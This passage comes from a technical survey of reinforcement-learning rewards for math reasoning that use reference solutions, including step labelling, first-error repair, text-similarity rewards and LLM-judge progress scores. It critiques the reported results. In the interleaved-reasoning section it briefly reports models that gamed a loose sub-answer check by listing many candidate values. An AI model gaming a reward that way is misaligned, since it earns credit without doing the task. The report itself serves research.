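2. It explains how the step compares with that material.
3. It names the type of error, if there is one, and gives the step +1 for correct or −1 for incorrect.

One step can match several reference steps, because an attempt may do in one line what the reference solution does in three. A step can also match none, such as "2lw = 48" in the rectangle example, which the labelling model can still derive from the area in the problem statement.

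Llama-3 8B labelled the steps, with five worked examples in the prompt. Rizvi and colleagues compared its labels with their own manual labels on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions.

| Labels | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| Alignment with the reference solution | 87.5% | 76.2% |

Although the totals were similar, alignment tended to accept wrong steps, while sampling tended to reject correct ones. Alignment recognized more than 80% of the correct steps, and more than 80% of the steps it labeled wrong were wrong. Sampling found more than 80% of the wrong steps, and more than 80% of the steps it labeled correct were correct. Sampling's tendency to reject correct steps is what one would expect if the model often fails to finish from a valid step. Alignment also used fewer tokens, about 4,600 per solution on MATH compared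 with 10,600 for sampling.

The labels improved accuracy only slightly. With 20 attempts per problem on a 500-problem MATH test, majority voting scored 23.4%, weighting the votes by an outcome reward model scored 23.8%, and weighting them by a process reward model trained on the new labels scored 24.1%. The process model's gain over the outcome model amounts to one or two problems, though it grew to 1.2 percentage points with 256 attempts. The alignment-trained model and a Math-Shepherd reward model tied at 35.4% on MATH, and scored 87.8% and 87.7% respectively on GSM8K.

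ProcessBench, the benchmark of checked solutions, reveals a weakness that does not appear in these averages. Rizvi and colleagues report that, on MATH problems, their Llama-based reward model accepted 91.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 6.1% of the faulty ones. Their smaller Qwen-based model accepted 89.2% and found the first error in 16.0%. For a larger Qwen model trained on OpenAI's human labels, the figures were 90.1% and 48.0%. That model also had about six times as many training samples and specialized in mathematics, so the labels do not explain the whole difference. A reward model that accepts nearly every solution will rarely reject a sound alternative method, but it also does little to favor one over a faulty solution.

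Rizvi and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to prefer one attempt over another in each pair. The preferred attempt needed a correct answer and a higher average step label, and the other needed a wrong answer. The model reached 23.4% on MATH, against 23.1% when only the final answers determined the pairs. Because every pair needs a correct attempt, problems the model never solves contribute no pairs, and the step labels can't provide partial credit on them.

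### Repairing the first wrong step

InT, the method of Yang and colleagues, does address problems that the model fails to solve. It uses the reference solution to repair a failed attempt and trains the model on the repair. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, both to write the attempts and to correct them:

1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
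2. It then reads the reference solution and goes through its own attempt step by step, writing down whether each step is correct.
3. It picks the first critical error. The prompt defines this as a factual or logical mistake that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that the attempt doesn't correct later.
4. It writes one replacement step, which may sketch what to do next but may not give away the answer.
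5. Starting from the correct opening and the replacement, it writes 32 continuations. The repair enters the training set only if at least one continuation gets the right answer.
6. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the correct opening plus the replacement, and ordinary GRPO with outcome reward follows.

The repair step worked better than any simpler way of continuing. Yang and colleagues tested it on the 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times, with 32 continuations for each problem.

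| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Correct opening | 31 | 0.07% |
| Correct opening and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Correct opening and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Correct opening and a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

Deleting the wrong step hardly helped, perhaps because the model repeated the mistake or did not know how to proceed from there. Replacing it raised the success rate about 22-fold, and most of this gain required the reference solution. That part of the gain may have come partly from locating the error better and partly from putting an idea from the reference solution into the attempt, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote better replacements, which led to solutions on 101 problems.

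For the full training run, Yang and colleagues collected repairs for 1,076 hard problems. They mainly compared their method with GRPO alone, giving the model hints from reference solutions, first training it to copy reference solutions, and first training it on complete rewrites it produced from its failed attempts. The table gives scores on the training problems and an average over four sets of competition problems, two scored on single attempts and two allowing eight attempts.

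| Training | Average on four test sets | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| GRPO alone | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| GRPO with hints | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Copying reference solutions, then GRPO | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Training on complete rewrites, then GRPO | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| InT, then GRPO | 34.9 | 28.8 |

InT leads GRPO alone by 5.5 points in the published averages, which include the training problems, and by 3.0 points on the test sets alone. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the untrained model scored 11.7%, GRPO alone 23.5% and InT 25.6%. The headline gain of nearly 14 points compares InT with the untrained model. The difference between InT and GRPO alone is small, equivalent to less than one of the 40 problems that Yang and colleagues chose from the benchmark for testing.

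Training the model to copy the reference solutions left it worse than no training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reference text is too unlike what the model would write, and that learning to reproduce it disturbs the model's existing reasoning. A repaired attempt is mostly the model's own text, since the replacement usually has fewer than 200 tokens and a full attempt averages nearly 7,000. In a separate test on 235 problems, a model trained on just the opening and the replacement of each repaired attempt solved 202, while a model also trained on the successful continuation solved 111.

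### Crediting what comes before the error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, also look for the first error but don't write a correct step to replace it. Their method, VPPO, uses a process reward model only to find where a failed attempt goes wrong. They argue that the first error has a definite position, while the exact score of a step is hard to interpret. Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average 34% of the steps came before it.

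A correct attempt earns 1, as under outcome reward. In a failed attempt, the text before the first error earns α, a number between 0 and 1, and the rest earns 0. The rewarded part can also stop somewhat earlier. A failed attempt's average reward per token is therefore α times the share of its text that earns the reward. VPPO subtracts the group's average from each token's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

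Suppose α = 0.5 and the first 34% of the text is correct in each of eight failed attempts. The group average is then 0.17. Tokens before the first error get an advantage of 0.5 − 0.17 = +0.33, and the rest get −0.17. The group now provides a training signal, and it doesn't penalize the correct opening for the later error.

When most attempts in a group succeed, subtracting the average can give a good opening a negative value. If six of eight attempts are correct, the average rises to about 0.79, and the opening of a failed attempt gets 0.5 − 0.79 = −0.29. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues replace such negative values with zero.

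This method treats attempts B and C from the rectangle problem more fairly than counting reference points does. Suppose that C, which uses the alternative method, writes d² = (l + w)² − 2lw on its own line before forgetting to double the area, and that the group has four attempts like B and four like C, with lines of equal length. The first four of B's five lines are correct, as are the first two of C's four. The group average is 0.325, and the correct lines in both attempts get +0.175. Counting reference points put every token of C below average, including those that set up a valid method.

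Liu and colleagues used AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, to test whether good openings are useful. For eight problems, all 32 initial attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. These successes may be partly due to the extra tries, because each opening got 32 continuations and a problem could get up to about a thousand in total. If every try had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, with or without the opening, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time in 32 tries and about 64% of the time in 1,024. In the InT experiment, where each condition had 32 tries, a correct opening did no better than a fresh start.

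Good openings can still be worth reinforcing, since a penalty on the next step pushes the model toward other continuations. Liu and colleagues prove that VPPO needs fewer attempts than outcome reward in a simple model, a tree of possible steps with H levels and few correct paths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, outcome reward needs at least about 2ᴴ/H attempts to learn a nearly optimal policy, while VPPO needs at most about H. With 20 levels, these bounds are roughly 52,000 and 20 attempts. They also report that VPPO has higher pass@1 and pass@k on several benchmarks than outcome reward and earlier uses of process reward models.

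All this depends on finding the error. In the ProcessBench results that Rizvi and colleagues list, even the reward model trained on human labels found the first error in only 48% of faulty MATH solutions and 30% of faulty solutions to harder Omni-MATH problems. Newer reward models may do better. VPPO rewards wrong steps if the detector places the error too late, and if the detector flags a correct but unfamiliar step as an error, VPPO penalizes that step and everything that follows from it.

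### Valid steps outside the reference solution

The methods differ in what label they give a valid step that the reference solution does not contain.

| Source of labels | Does the labeller see the reference solution? | Label for a valid step outside it |
|---|---|---|
| People, Uesato and colleagues | yes | correct, if the annotator follows the definition |
| People, Lightman and colleagues | no, only the answer | positive, or neutral if it is a poor suggestion |
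| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd | no, only the answer | depends on whether the model can finish from there |
| Alignment, Rizvi and colleagues | yes | correct, if the model can justify it without a matching reference step |
| First-error search, Yang and colleagues | yes | no error, unless the model wrongly finds a factual or logical fault |
| First-error search, Liu and colleagues | depends on how the reward model was made | depends on what the reward model learned |

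None of these definitions requires a step to agree with the reference solution to get a good label, which is an improvement on counting reference points. But a labeller who has just read one solution may find it hard to judge a different one on its own merits. Uesato and colleagues initially asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step as well as mark it. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the attempt had been following a different, valid approach. The researchers dropped the rewriting task partly for this reason. Their observation is informal and concerns corrections rather than labels, but the annotators had passed a test of their ability to find mistakes.

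Rigid matching also produces poorer labels. DIVERSE, an earlier labelling method, aligned each step with a single other step without reasoning about whether the step was correct. Rizvi and colleagues quote it as 75.6% accurate on GSM8K, about 12 points below their own method, although the two figures come from different samples. When Uesato and colleagues replaced human labels with DIVERSE's heuristic of comparing intermediate numerical results, the final-answer error rate rose from 14.1% to 15.9%.

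Rizvi and colleagues claim that their more flexible alignment does not penalize valid alternative solutions. It recognizes a high share of correct steps, which partly supports the claim. Their detailed figures separate steps that match one other step from steps that match several, but do not give separate results for steps that match nothing, which matter most for the claim.

A wrong label on such a step would have a limited effect in their fine-tuning. Suppose attempt A solves the rectangle problem in five valid steps by the alternative method, but the labelling model labels two of them wrong because they aren't in the reference solution. A's average label is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Attempt B, with four correct steps and a wrong answer, averages (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The pair drops out of training because A no longer has the higher average. The model does not learn to prefer B, since B's answer is wrong,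 but it loses an example that would have taught it to prefer A.

Even when InT labels a valid step correctly, the model can still learn to abandon the method that step belongs to. In attempt C, the critical error is the missing factor of 2. A good replacement could keep the method, with d² = 100 − 2 × 24, or switch to the reference method and find the sides from t² − 10t + 24 = 0. Both avoid the error and can lead to the right answer, so both would pass the filter. A model that sees the reference solution while writing the replacement may well choose the second. Yang and colleagues measure how many problems the repaired attempts solve, which does not distinguish a repair from a change of method.

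## Experiments that reward similarity to reference steps

A short program can score a step by comparing its text with a reference step, whereas labelling the step as right or wrong requires a person or model to judge it, or a batch of sampled continuations. The comparison takes little compute and produces a score even when no attempt reaches the correct answer, but it doesn't check whether the step is valid.

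### Writing the next step

Deng and colleagues propose supervised reinforcement learning (SRL) for problems on which copying and outcome reward both do badly. SRL turns each reference solution into a series of short exercises. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to keep to the original reasoning, first rewrites the solution as numbered steps with short titles. In exercise k, the model being trained receives the problem and steps 1 to k − 1 and has to write step k. By their formula, a solution with N steps gives N − 1 exercises, because there is no exercise for the last step, which normally contains the answer.

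The model thinks in a private scratchpad for as long as it likes and then writes the step. Only the written step earns a score, so the model can reason in its own way as long as it ends up with something like the reference step. The score is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two texts and M is the length of the parts that match. Deng and colleagues compute it with SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then searches again to the left and right of that run, and adds up the lengths of all the runs it finds. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no character in common score 0. A response in the wrong format scores −1. The trainer samples eight responses to each exercise, and GRPO compares them. No part of the reward depends on whether the step is correct or whether it leads to the right answer.

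Suppose the reference step in the rectangle problem is "d^2=16+36", which has nine characters. Three possible steps score as follows.

| Written step | Valid? | Matching runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^2=100-48 | yes | "d^2=1" | 10/19, about 0.53 |
| d^2=36+16 | yes | "d^2=" and one two-digit number | 12/18, about 0.67 |
| d^2=16-36 | no | "d^2=16" and "36" | 16/18, about 0.89 |

The wrong step scores highest because it differs from the reference by only one character, the sign. Swapping the two terms of the sum lowers the score more than getting the sign wrong does, although the swapped sum is the same calculation. If four of the eight responses were "d^2=100-48" and the other four were "d^2=16-36", each valid response would get an advantage of −1 and each wrong one +1.

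### What SRL gained

Deng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model from their fine-tuning test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 1,000 problems and DeepSeek R1 solutions. They held out 60 of the problems to choose the best checkpoint. They tested it on AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva Math. They report seven scores, because the first three benchmarks each have one score from a single answer per problem and another averaged over 32 samples.

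| Training | Stated average of the seven scores |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Copying R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Copying R1's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Copying final solutions, then outcome reward | 17.4 |
| Outcome reward, starting from partial reference solutions (R³) | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole reference solution | 25.9 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

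In this table, Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for SRL, but the seven scores they list average 26.9. Every other average matches its scores. Either the SRL average or one of its scores is wrong, and the mismatch appears in both the first version of the paper, from October 2025, and the later revision. If the scores are right, SRL's lead over outcome reward is 2.3 points instead of 3.1.

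Three more correct answers on AIME also account for 1.4 points of SRL's 2.3-point lead over outcome reward. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so with one answer per problem, each additional correct answer adds 3.3 points. SRL solved five problems on AIME 2024 and four on AIME 2025, while outcome reward solved three on each. On the averages over 32 samples, which are steadier, SRL is ahead on AIME 2024 (13.2 against 11.1) but slightly behind on AMC 2023 (51.5 against 52.0) and AIME 2025 (7.1 against 7.4). On Minerva Math, with one answer per problem, SRL scores 36.4 against 33.8.

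The experiment convincingly shows that SRL avoids the large drop in performance that came from training the model to copy the same solutions. It is less clear whether SRL beats outcome reward by a useful margin. Results were similar for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 16.4 before training, 17.7 after outcome reward alone and 19.5 after SRL followed by outcome reward, but Deng and colleagues give no score for SRL alone at that size.

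They also applied SRL to software repair, where a step is a command such as a file search or an edit. They split 5,000 demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the problems when given the files that needed changing. The untrained model fixed 5.8%, and SWE-Gym-7B, which others had fine-tuned from the same starting model, fixed 8.4%. When the models had to find the files themselves, they fixed 8.6%, 3.2% and 4.2%, respectively.

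Deng and colleagues call the comparison with SWE-Gym-7B direct and fair, but the two models must have learned from different demonstrations, because SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed. Better demonstrations could explain some or even most of the gap. A fair test of the reward would use a comparison model fine-tuned on the same 5,000 demonstrations.

### Why a crude match can still help

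A score that ranks a sign error above a valid step can still improve a model, possibly because the context leaves few likely ways to continue. In the exercise with the reference step "d^2=16+36", the earlier steps have already given the model the sides 4 and 6, so it will nearly always apply Pythagoras' theorem to them and hardly ever write "d^2=100-48". If most sensible continuations look like the reference step, then text that looks different is often a mistake. Deng and colleagues found that adding the title of the next step to the prompt improved performance. This narrows the choice further, since a title like "Find the sides" would give away the method.

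The context helps least where two methods diverge. After l + w = 10, the reference solution continues with "t^2-10t+24=0" and the alternative method with "d^2=(l+w)^2-2lw". The alternative step scores 8/27, or about 0.30, against the reference step, while the incorrect equation "t^2-10t-24=0" scores about 0.92. SRL would therefore discourage the alternative method at its first distinctive step. Since every later exercise starts from the reference solution's steps, the model also gets no practice completing the alternative method.

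Another explanation is that GRPO standardizes scores within each group, so adding the same amount to all eight, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing. A perfectly good step can score only 0.6 without causing a problem if good steps usually score higher than bad ones in the same group. A crude measure can rank them correctly fairly often, because many bad responses are off topic, solve the wrong subproblem or contain the wrong quantities, and so share less text with the reference.

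A single malformed response can change a valid step's advantage from negative to positive. If a response in the wrong format, which scores −1, replaces one of the four sign errors above, the mean score drops to 0.47. The advantage of the valid steps rises from −1 to about +0.09, and the remaining sign errors get +0.72. Training now slightly reinforces the valid steps, even though their own scores have not changed.

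No experiment has isolated either explanation. Deng and colleagues compared SRL with a reward for similarity to the whole reference solution, in which the model gets no partial solution to start from. That version averaged 25.9, a point below SRL's recalculated 26.9. The result fits the idea that context makes text matching more reliable. But cutting solutions into steps also gives the model shorter texts to write, more exercises and a separate score for each step, and any of these could help.

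R³, an earlier method reimplemented on the same problems, also starts the model partway through the reference solution, but it rewards only the final answer. The starting point is near the end at first and then moves progressively earlier. R³'s average of 26.6 is practically the same as SRL's recalculated average, so much of the gain may come from practising on partly solved problems, regardless of the reward. R³ can also reward a model for departing from the reference solution and finishing in its own way, which text matching cannot do.

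The closest evidence on the ranking explanation is an experiment with SRL's filter, which discards exercises on which the eight scores hardly differ. Without the filter, SRL averaged 24.7, almost exactly the score of the untrained model. Differences between the scores in a group therefore evidently matter, but this doesn't show that better steps get higher scores. One could test that by having experts judge the steps in each group and comparing their ranking with the similarity scores, or by training a model on shuffled scores. Deng and colleagues did neither, and they left other similarity functions to future work.

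### Other ways to compare text

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tests an even cruder comparison on medical questions. The reward is the number of different words that the model's reasoning shares with a larger model's reference text, divided by the number that appear in either, and multiplied by a factor that penalizes repetition. The reward ignores word order, so "36 = d² + 16" gets full marks against "d² = 16 + 36", although the two equations give different values for d². This reward provided some learning signal, but it was less effective than one based on paths through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The paper attributes the word-overlap reward's value to mentions of the right clinical entities, and acknowledges that the reward doesn't check the logic connecting them.

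A better measure of meaning would solve the problem with swapped terms, but it creates another problem when attempts are long. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a separate model with fixed weights to estimate how similar in meaning each step of a failed attempt is to each reference step. Agents repeat themselves a lot in long tasks. They look at the same page again, retry a command or use the same phrases to navigate, and each repetition can match a reference step well without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

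The method therefore rewards only new progress. A step earns credit if its similarity M to a reference step is above a threshold and that reference step comes after all those already credited. The credit is max(0, M − λ)/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.6 a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.75. Repeating a credited step earns nothing, however long the attempt. The drawback is that order matters even when it makes no difference to the task. An agent that does the third reference step first and then the first and second gets credit only for the third.

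Text matching is easier to justify for function calls than for proofs, because a correct call can usually take far fewer forms. *STAR* (2026) trains small models to call software functions and compares each call with a reference call. In one example, a call with the right function and main argument that omits an optional argument earns 0.5, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give 0. In another, a call that differs from the reference only in capitalization earns 1.

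### Looking for key results

A trainer can also ignore most of the text and search for a few important results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-VL*, do this for questions that combine text and images. They have GPT-4 extract several key steps, defined as the variables and equations that directly contribute to the answer, from each reference solution and shorten each step to a few words. They then write every key step in several equivalent ways, so a program can find 6/3 = 2 whether the model writes it as a plain fraction, in mathematical typesetting code or as "6 divided by 3 equals 2". This method, which they call soft matching, allows for differences in notation, but the attempt must still contain the result.

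An attempt earns 1 + 0.1k for a right answer, 0.1k for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer, where k is the share of key steps found in the attempt. It earns another point for structure if it describes the background, then reasons in steps, and gives the answer last. Training starts with a warm-up in which the model copies worked solutions, and continues with a version of GRPO on groups of four attempts.

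The key steps have a weight of only 0.1, but they can decide which attempts GRPO reinforces because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all four of the model's attempts at the rectangle problem are correct and have the required structure, two using the reference method and two the alternative. If the five reference points from the theory section are the key steps, the reference attempts score 2.10 and the alternative ones 2.06, since the latter contain only three of the five. The advantages are +1 and −1, so this difference of 0.04 pushes the model toward the reference method as strongly as a larger one would. Outcome reward alone would give these attempts zero advantage, because every answer is right.

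The structure point can also outweigh the answer. Attempt B, with four of the five key steps and a wrong answer, earns 1.08 if it has the required structure. Attempt A, which is correct, earns 1.06 without it. This should be uncommon after a warm-up that teaches the structure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the reward with a 7-billion-parameter model on MathVista, a collection of mathematical questions about images.

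| Training | MathVista score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Warm-up only | 61.2 in one table, 61.7 in another |
| Warm-up, then outcome reward | 62.3 |
| Warm-up, then answer and key steps | 62.4 |
| Warm-up, then structure only | 61.9 |
| Warm-up, then answer, key steps and structure | 63.5 |

Adding credit for key steps to the outcome reward raised the score by 0.1 points, while the two published scores for the warm-up alone differ by 0.5 points. The full reward, which also includes structure, scored 1.2 points higher than outcome reward. But no run rewarded the answer and structure without key steps, so the gain could come from structure, from key steps combined with structure, or from chance.

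In the paper's main comparison, the full method averaged 57.1 over eight tests, compared with 53.3 for the untrained model and 51.4 for GRPO with outcome reward. This comparison is more impressive but less informative, because the GRPO model had no warm-up and the MathVista results suggest that the warm-up accounts for a large part of the gain.

StructReward, the method of Li and colleagues that pays step credit only when the final answer is right, raised the average on four multimodal tests for all three model sizes:

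| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.8 | 54.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.3 | 64.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.2 | 70.6 | 4.4 |

All twelve individual scores improved, so the complete training procedure probably works, but it's unclear how much the step reward contributes. The procedure also includes fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions and two kinds of extra training. In one, the model judges its own attempts and picks the correct one from a pair. In the other, it finds an error that a stronger model has planted in a correct solution. On the 4B model, leaving out the judging exercises lowered the average by 0.9 points, and leaving out the planted errors lowered it by 1.4. Li and colleagues did not report a run without the step reward, and they trained each version only once. They acknowledge that the main results don't isolate which part of the reward produces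 the gains.

### Checking intermediate answers

*Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most useful comparison of when to give intermediate credit. The paper's model alternates between private thinking and public partial answers. It trained on two datasets with known sub-answers. One has logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, and the other has questions that require linking several facts in sequence. A sub-answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the known one after minor text clean-up.

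An earlier, looser test accepted a sub-answer if the known answer appeared anywhere in it. Models soon wrote very long sub-answers that listed many possible values, one of which was likely to be right.

All three of their credit rules pay 0.5 when every sub-answer is right. They differ when some are wrong:

- *All-or-none* pays nothing.
- *Partial credit* pays 0.5 times the share of sub-answers that are right.
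- *Time-discounted credit* weights each right sub-answer by 1/k, where k is the position at which the model first gives it, then adds up the weights, divides by the number of known sub-answers and multiplies by 0.5.

If a problem has three sub-answers and the model gets only the first two right, partial credit gives a reward of 0.33, and time-discounted credit gives 0.5 × (1 + 1/2)/3 = 0.25. If the model gets only the last two right, the reward would be 0.33 under partial credit but 0.14 under the time discount.

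Xie and colleagues give the credit only when the final answer is right, the format is valid, and accuracy on the current training batch has not fallen by 5 percentage points or more since the previous batch. Because the final answer must be right, the credit can't help with problems that the model never solves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each rule and tested it on five datasets.

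| Credit for sub-answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| Always on | 39.2% |
| Conditional, partial credit | 47.8% |
| Conditional, all-or-none | 48.9% |
| Conditional, time-discounted | 50.1% |

Always giving partial credit worked worse than giving none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the model pursued correct sub-answers at the expense of the final answer. This is expected from the theory of partial credit, since failed attempts still get credit for correct sub-answers. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three conditions. The batch condition may matter less than it seems, because chance alone probably makes accuracy on small batches vary by more than 5 points.

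The differences among the three conditional rules are small enough to treat with caution. Xie and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest test score for every training method, which inflates all the scores and favors methods whose scores fluctuate. The gain from conditional credit is much larger than those differences, and it also appeared with two other training algorithms, including GRPO. The gain was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 70.4% to 74.3%.

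The timing of sub-answers within the attempt also mattered. When the model gave them all after it had finished thinking, credit raised the average on four datasets from 31.7% to 33.1%. When it gave them along the way, credit raised the average from 34.6% to 44.9%. This fits the idea that a correct sub-answer helps with the reasoning that follows it.

For mathematics, the benefit is less clear. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% on hard competition problems with time-discounted credit and 28.8% without, but an ordinary model that thinks first and then answers scored 32.3%. The training problems included none of this kind, and they are also a weak test of how such credit treats alternative methods. Nearly every way to find the birthplace of a film's director requires the director's name, but in mathematics, as in the rectangle problem, an alternative method can often skip a sub-answer.

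### How likely the reasoning makes the answer

A last way to get a graded score from a reference solution compares no steps at all. VeriFree, the method of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), lets the model write its reasoning z for a problem x, removes whatever answer it gave and puts the reference answer y* in its place. The reward is the probability that the model itself assigns to that answer:

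R = π(y* | x, z)

where π is the model. *DARL* (2026) describes a similar reward in an earlier method called RLPR. The aim is to train on subjects where software can't easily check an answer.

If only one wording of the answer counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average outcome reward over all the answers the model might give after the reasoning z. Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 2% after one line of reasoning and 0.1% after another. If the model samples one answer after each, the outcome reward will almost always be 0 for both. VeriFree gives them rewards of 0.02 and 0.001, so it can tell them apart even if the model never samples the correct answer.

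The update has two parts, both weighted by R. One makes the reasoning more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, which is supervised fine-tuning on the answer alone. When every line of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability near zero, both parts nearly vanish. The method removes the randomness of sampling an answer, but a problem much too hard for the model still provides almost no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge the differences within a group, including those unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

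VeriFree treats alternative methods more evenly than any form of step matching does, because its reward doesn't use the reference steps. In the rectangle problem, both methods can make 2√13 the likely answer. However, the reward still depends on the form of the answer. Reasoning that ends with d = √52 is just as correct, but the model may then assign more probability to √52 as its answer and less to 2√13. The reward is also the same for sound and unsound reasoning if both make the reference answer equally likely.

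## Experiments in which a model judges progress toward the reference

Unlike text comparison, a language model judge can take account of what each line means. It compares the attempt with the reference solution to assess how far the attempt has got, while the model in training is given only the problem. How the reward treats alternative methods depends on the judge's instructions and how the judge interprets them.

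### A score from 1 to 5

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses judged progress to prepare a model for ordinary outcome reward. In the first stage, the model trains on problems it had failed 64 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per try, and the judge's scores are the reward. In the second, GRPO trains the model on the same family of problems with outcome reward alone. The judge can therefore make some mistakes, as long as the model comes out of the first stage producing enough correct attempts for the second to reinforce.

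In the main experiments, the judge is a copy of the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It gives a score from 1 to 5, which the software rescales to s = (score − 1)/4. Xiang and colleagues tell the judge to check the attempt rather than solve the problem, and not to supply missing steps or correct mistakes. They test two variants:

- The *whole-attempt variant* gives each attempt one score, and a GRPO-style update compares ten attempts at the same problem. (The paper's name for it is ExpRL-Outcome, although its reward does not depend only on the final answer.)
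- The *prefix variant*, ExpRL-Process, cuts an attempt at the "###" headings that the model usually writes between steps, and scores the attempt up to the end of each segment.

In the prefix variant, an attempt with k segments gets the rescaled scores s₁ to sₖ, and the advantages of its segments are

A₁ = s₁ − sₖ

Aₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁ for t > 1

Attempt B follows the reference method for the rectangle problem but makes a mistake at the end. Suppose it has four segments, which get scores of 2, 3, 4 and 3.

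| Segment | Score so far | s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| l + w = 10 and lw = 24 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 |
| the quadratic and the sides | 3 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| d² = 52 | 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| d = 4√13 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The formula rewards the two middle segments for raising the score and penalizes the slip. But the correct first segment gets the same penalty as the slip, because its score is below the final one. This happens in every attempt that ends with a higher score than it starts with, as most good attempts should. The advantages also always add up to zero, so if the segments are equally long, a good attempt gets no more credit in total than a bad one. (The training details mention advantages only for the segments before the last. If the software works that way, the slip itself gets no penalty.)

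An attempt without headings is a single segment, so the formula gives s₁ − s₁ = 0. This became common as headings largely disappeared during training. At the start, 98.3% of attempts contained at least one heading, but afterwards many contained one or none. Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the length limit, since any attempt longer than 16,384 tokens earns 0. Headings remained more common in a run without the limit, but that run also used a different model.

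Two other formulas for turning prefix scores into advantages gave similar results. The whole-attempt variant, which doesn't credit particular steps within an attempt, also did about as well as the prefix variant. The benefit of ExpRL therefore doesn't seem to depend much on crediting exactly the right step.

### What the judge accepts as progress

For the prefix variant, Xiang and colleagues instruct the judge to pick two to six checkpoints from the reference solution and decide which of them a step establishes, supports or contradicts. A step that takes a different approach counts only if it explicitly supports "the same necessary intermediate claims".

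The rule can be read in more than one way when applied to Attempt A, which solves the rectangle problem by the alternative method. Its line d² = 100 − 48 = 52 establishes a result that the reference solution also needs. The line before it, d² = (l + w)² − 2lw, contains the whole idea of the method but appears nowhere in the reference solution. A lenient judge could accept it as support for d² = 52, and a strict one could call it irrelevant. The word "necessary" doesn't settle which is right, because finding the sides is necessary for the reference method but not for the problem, and the judge also has to treat the reference solution as the main guide. However the judge reads the rule, a method that shares only the final answer with the reference solution can earn little before its last line.

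The published instructions also don't quite fit the formula. The judge is asked about a single step and must not fill in earlier ones, whereas the formula requires scores for everything written so far. If the judge scores each step on its own, sₜ − sₜ₋₁ no longer measures progress. A strong step after another strong step gets 0, and a routine but correct step after a strong one gets a penalty.

The instructions for the whole-attempt variant contain no rule about other approaches. The judge has to estimate how likely a model would be, after this reasoning, to write exactly the reference solution. It also has to consider whether the reasoning is sound and whether its conclusion matches. At one point the instructions treat the reference solution as if it were just the final answer, and on that reading attempt A deserves a 5. It deserves less if the instructions are taken literally, since a model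 that has just used the alternative method wouldn't go on to write out the quadratic. Xiang and colleagues don't report how the judge scored correct attempts that used another method, so it is unclear which reading the judge followed.

### Results after outcome-reward training

The comparison includes a model first trained to copy the reference solutions, one trained with outcome reward in both stages, and one first trained with *self-distillation*, in which the same model serves as student and teacher. The student writes an attempt from the problem alone. The teacher has extra information in its prompt and writes nothing; it only computes the probability of each token in the student's attempt. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise.

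Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use error messages or the model's own successful attempts as the extra information. They raised accuracy on programming problems to 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO. Xiang and colleagues give the teacher the reference solution instead. For a teacher that sees a solution y*, *DemoPSD* (2026) gives the quantity to minimize as the sum over all tokens of

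KL( π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, y*, y so far) )

where KL measures how far the student's predictions for the next token are from the teacher's. In the formulation of Hübotter and colleagues, a token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.

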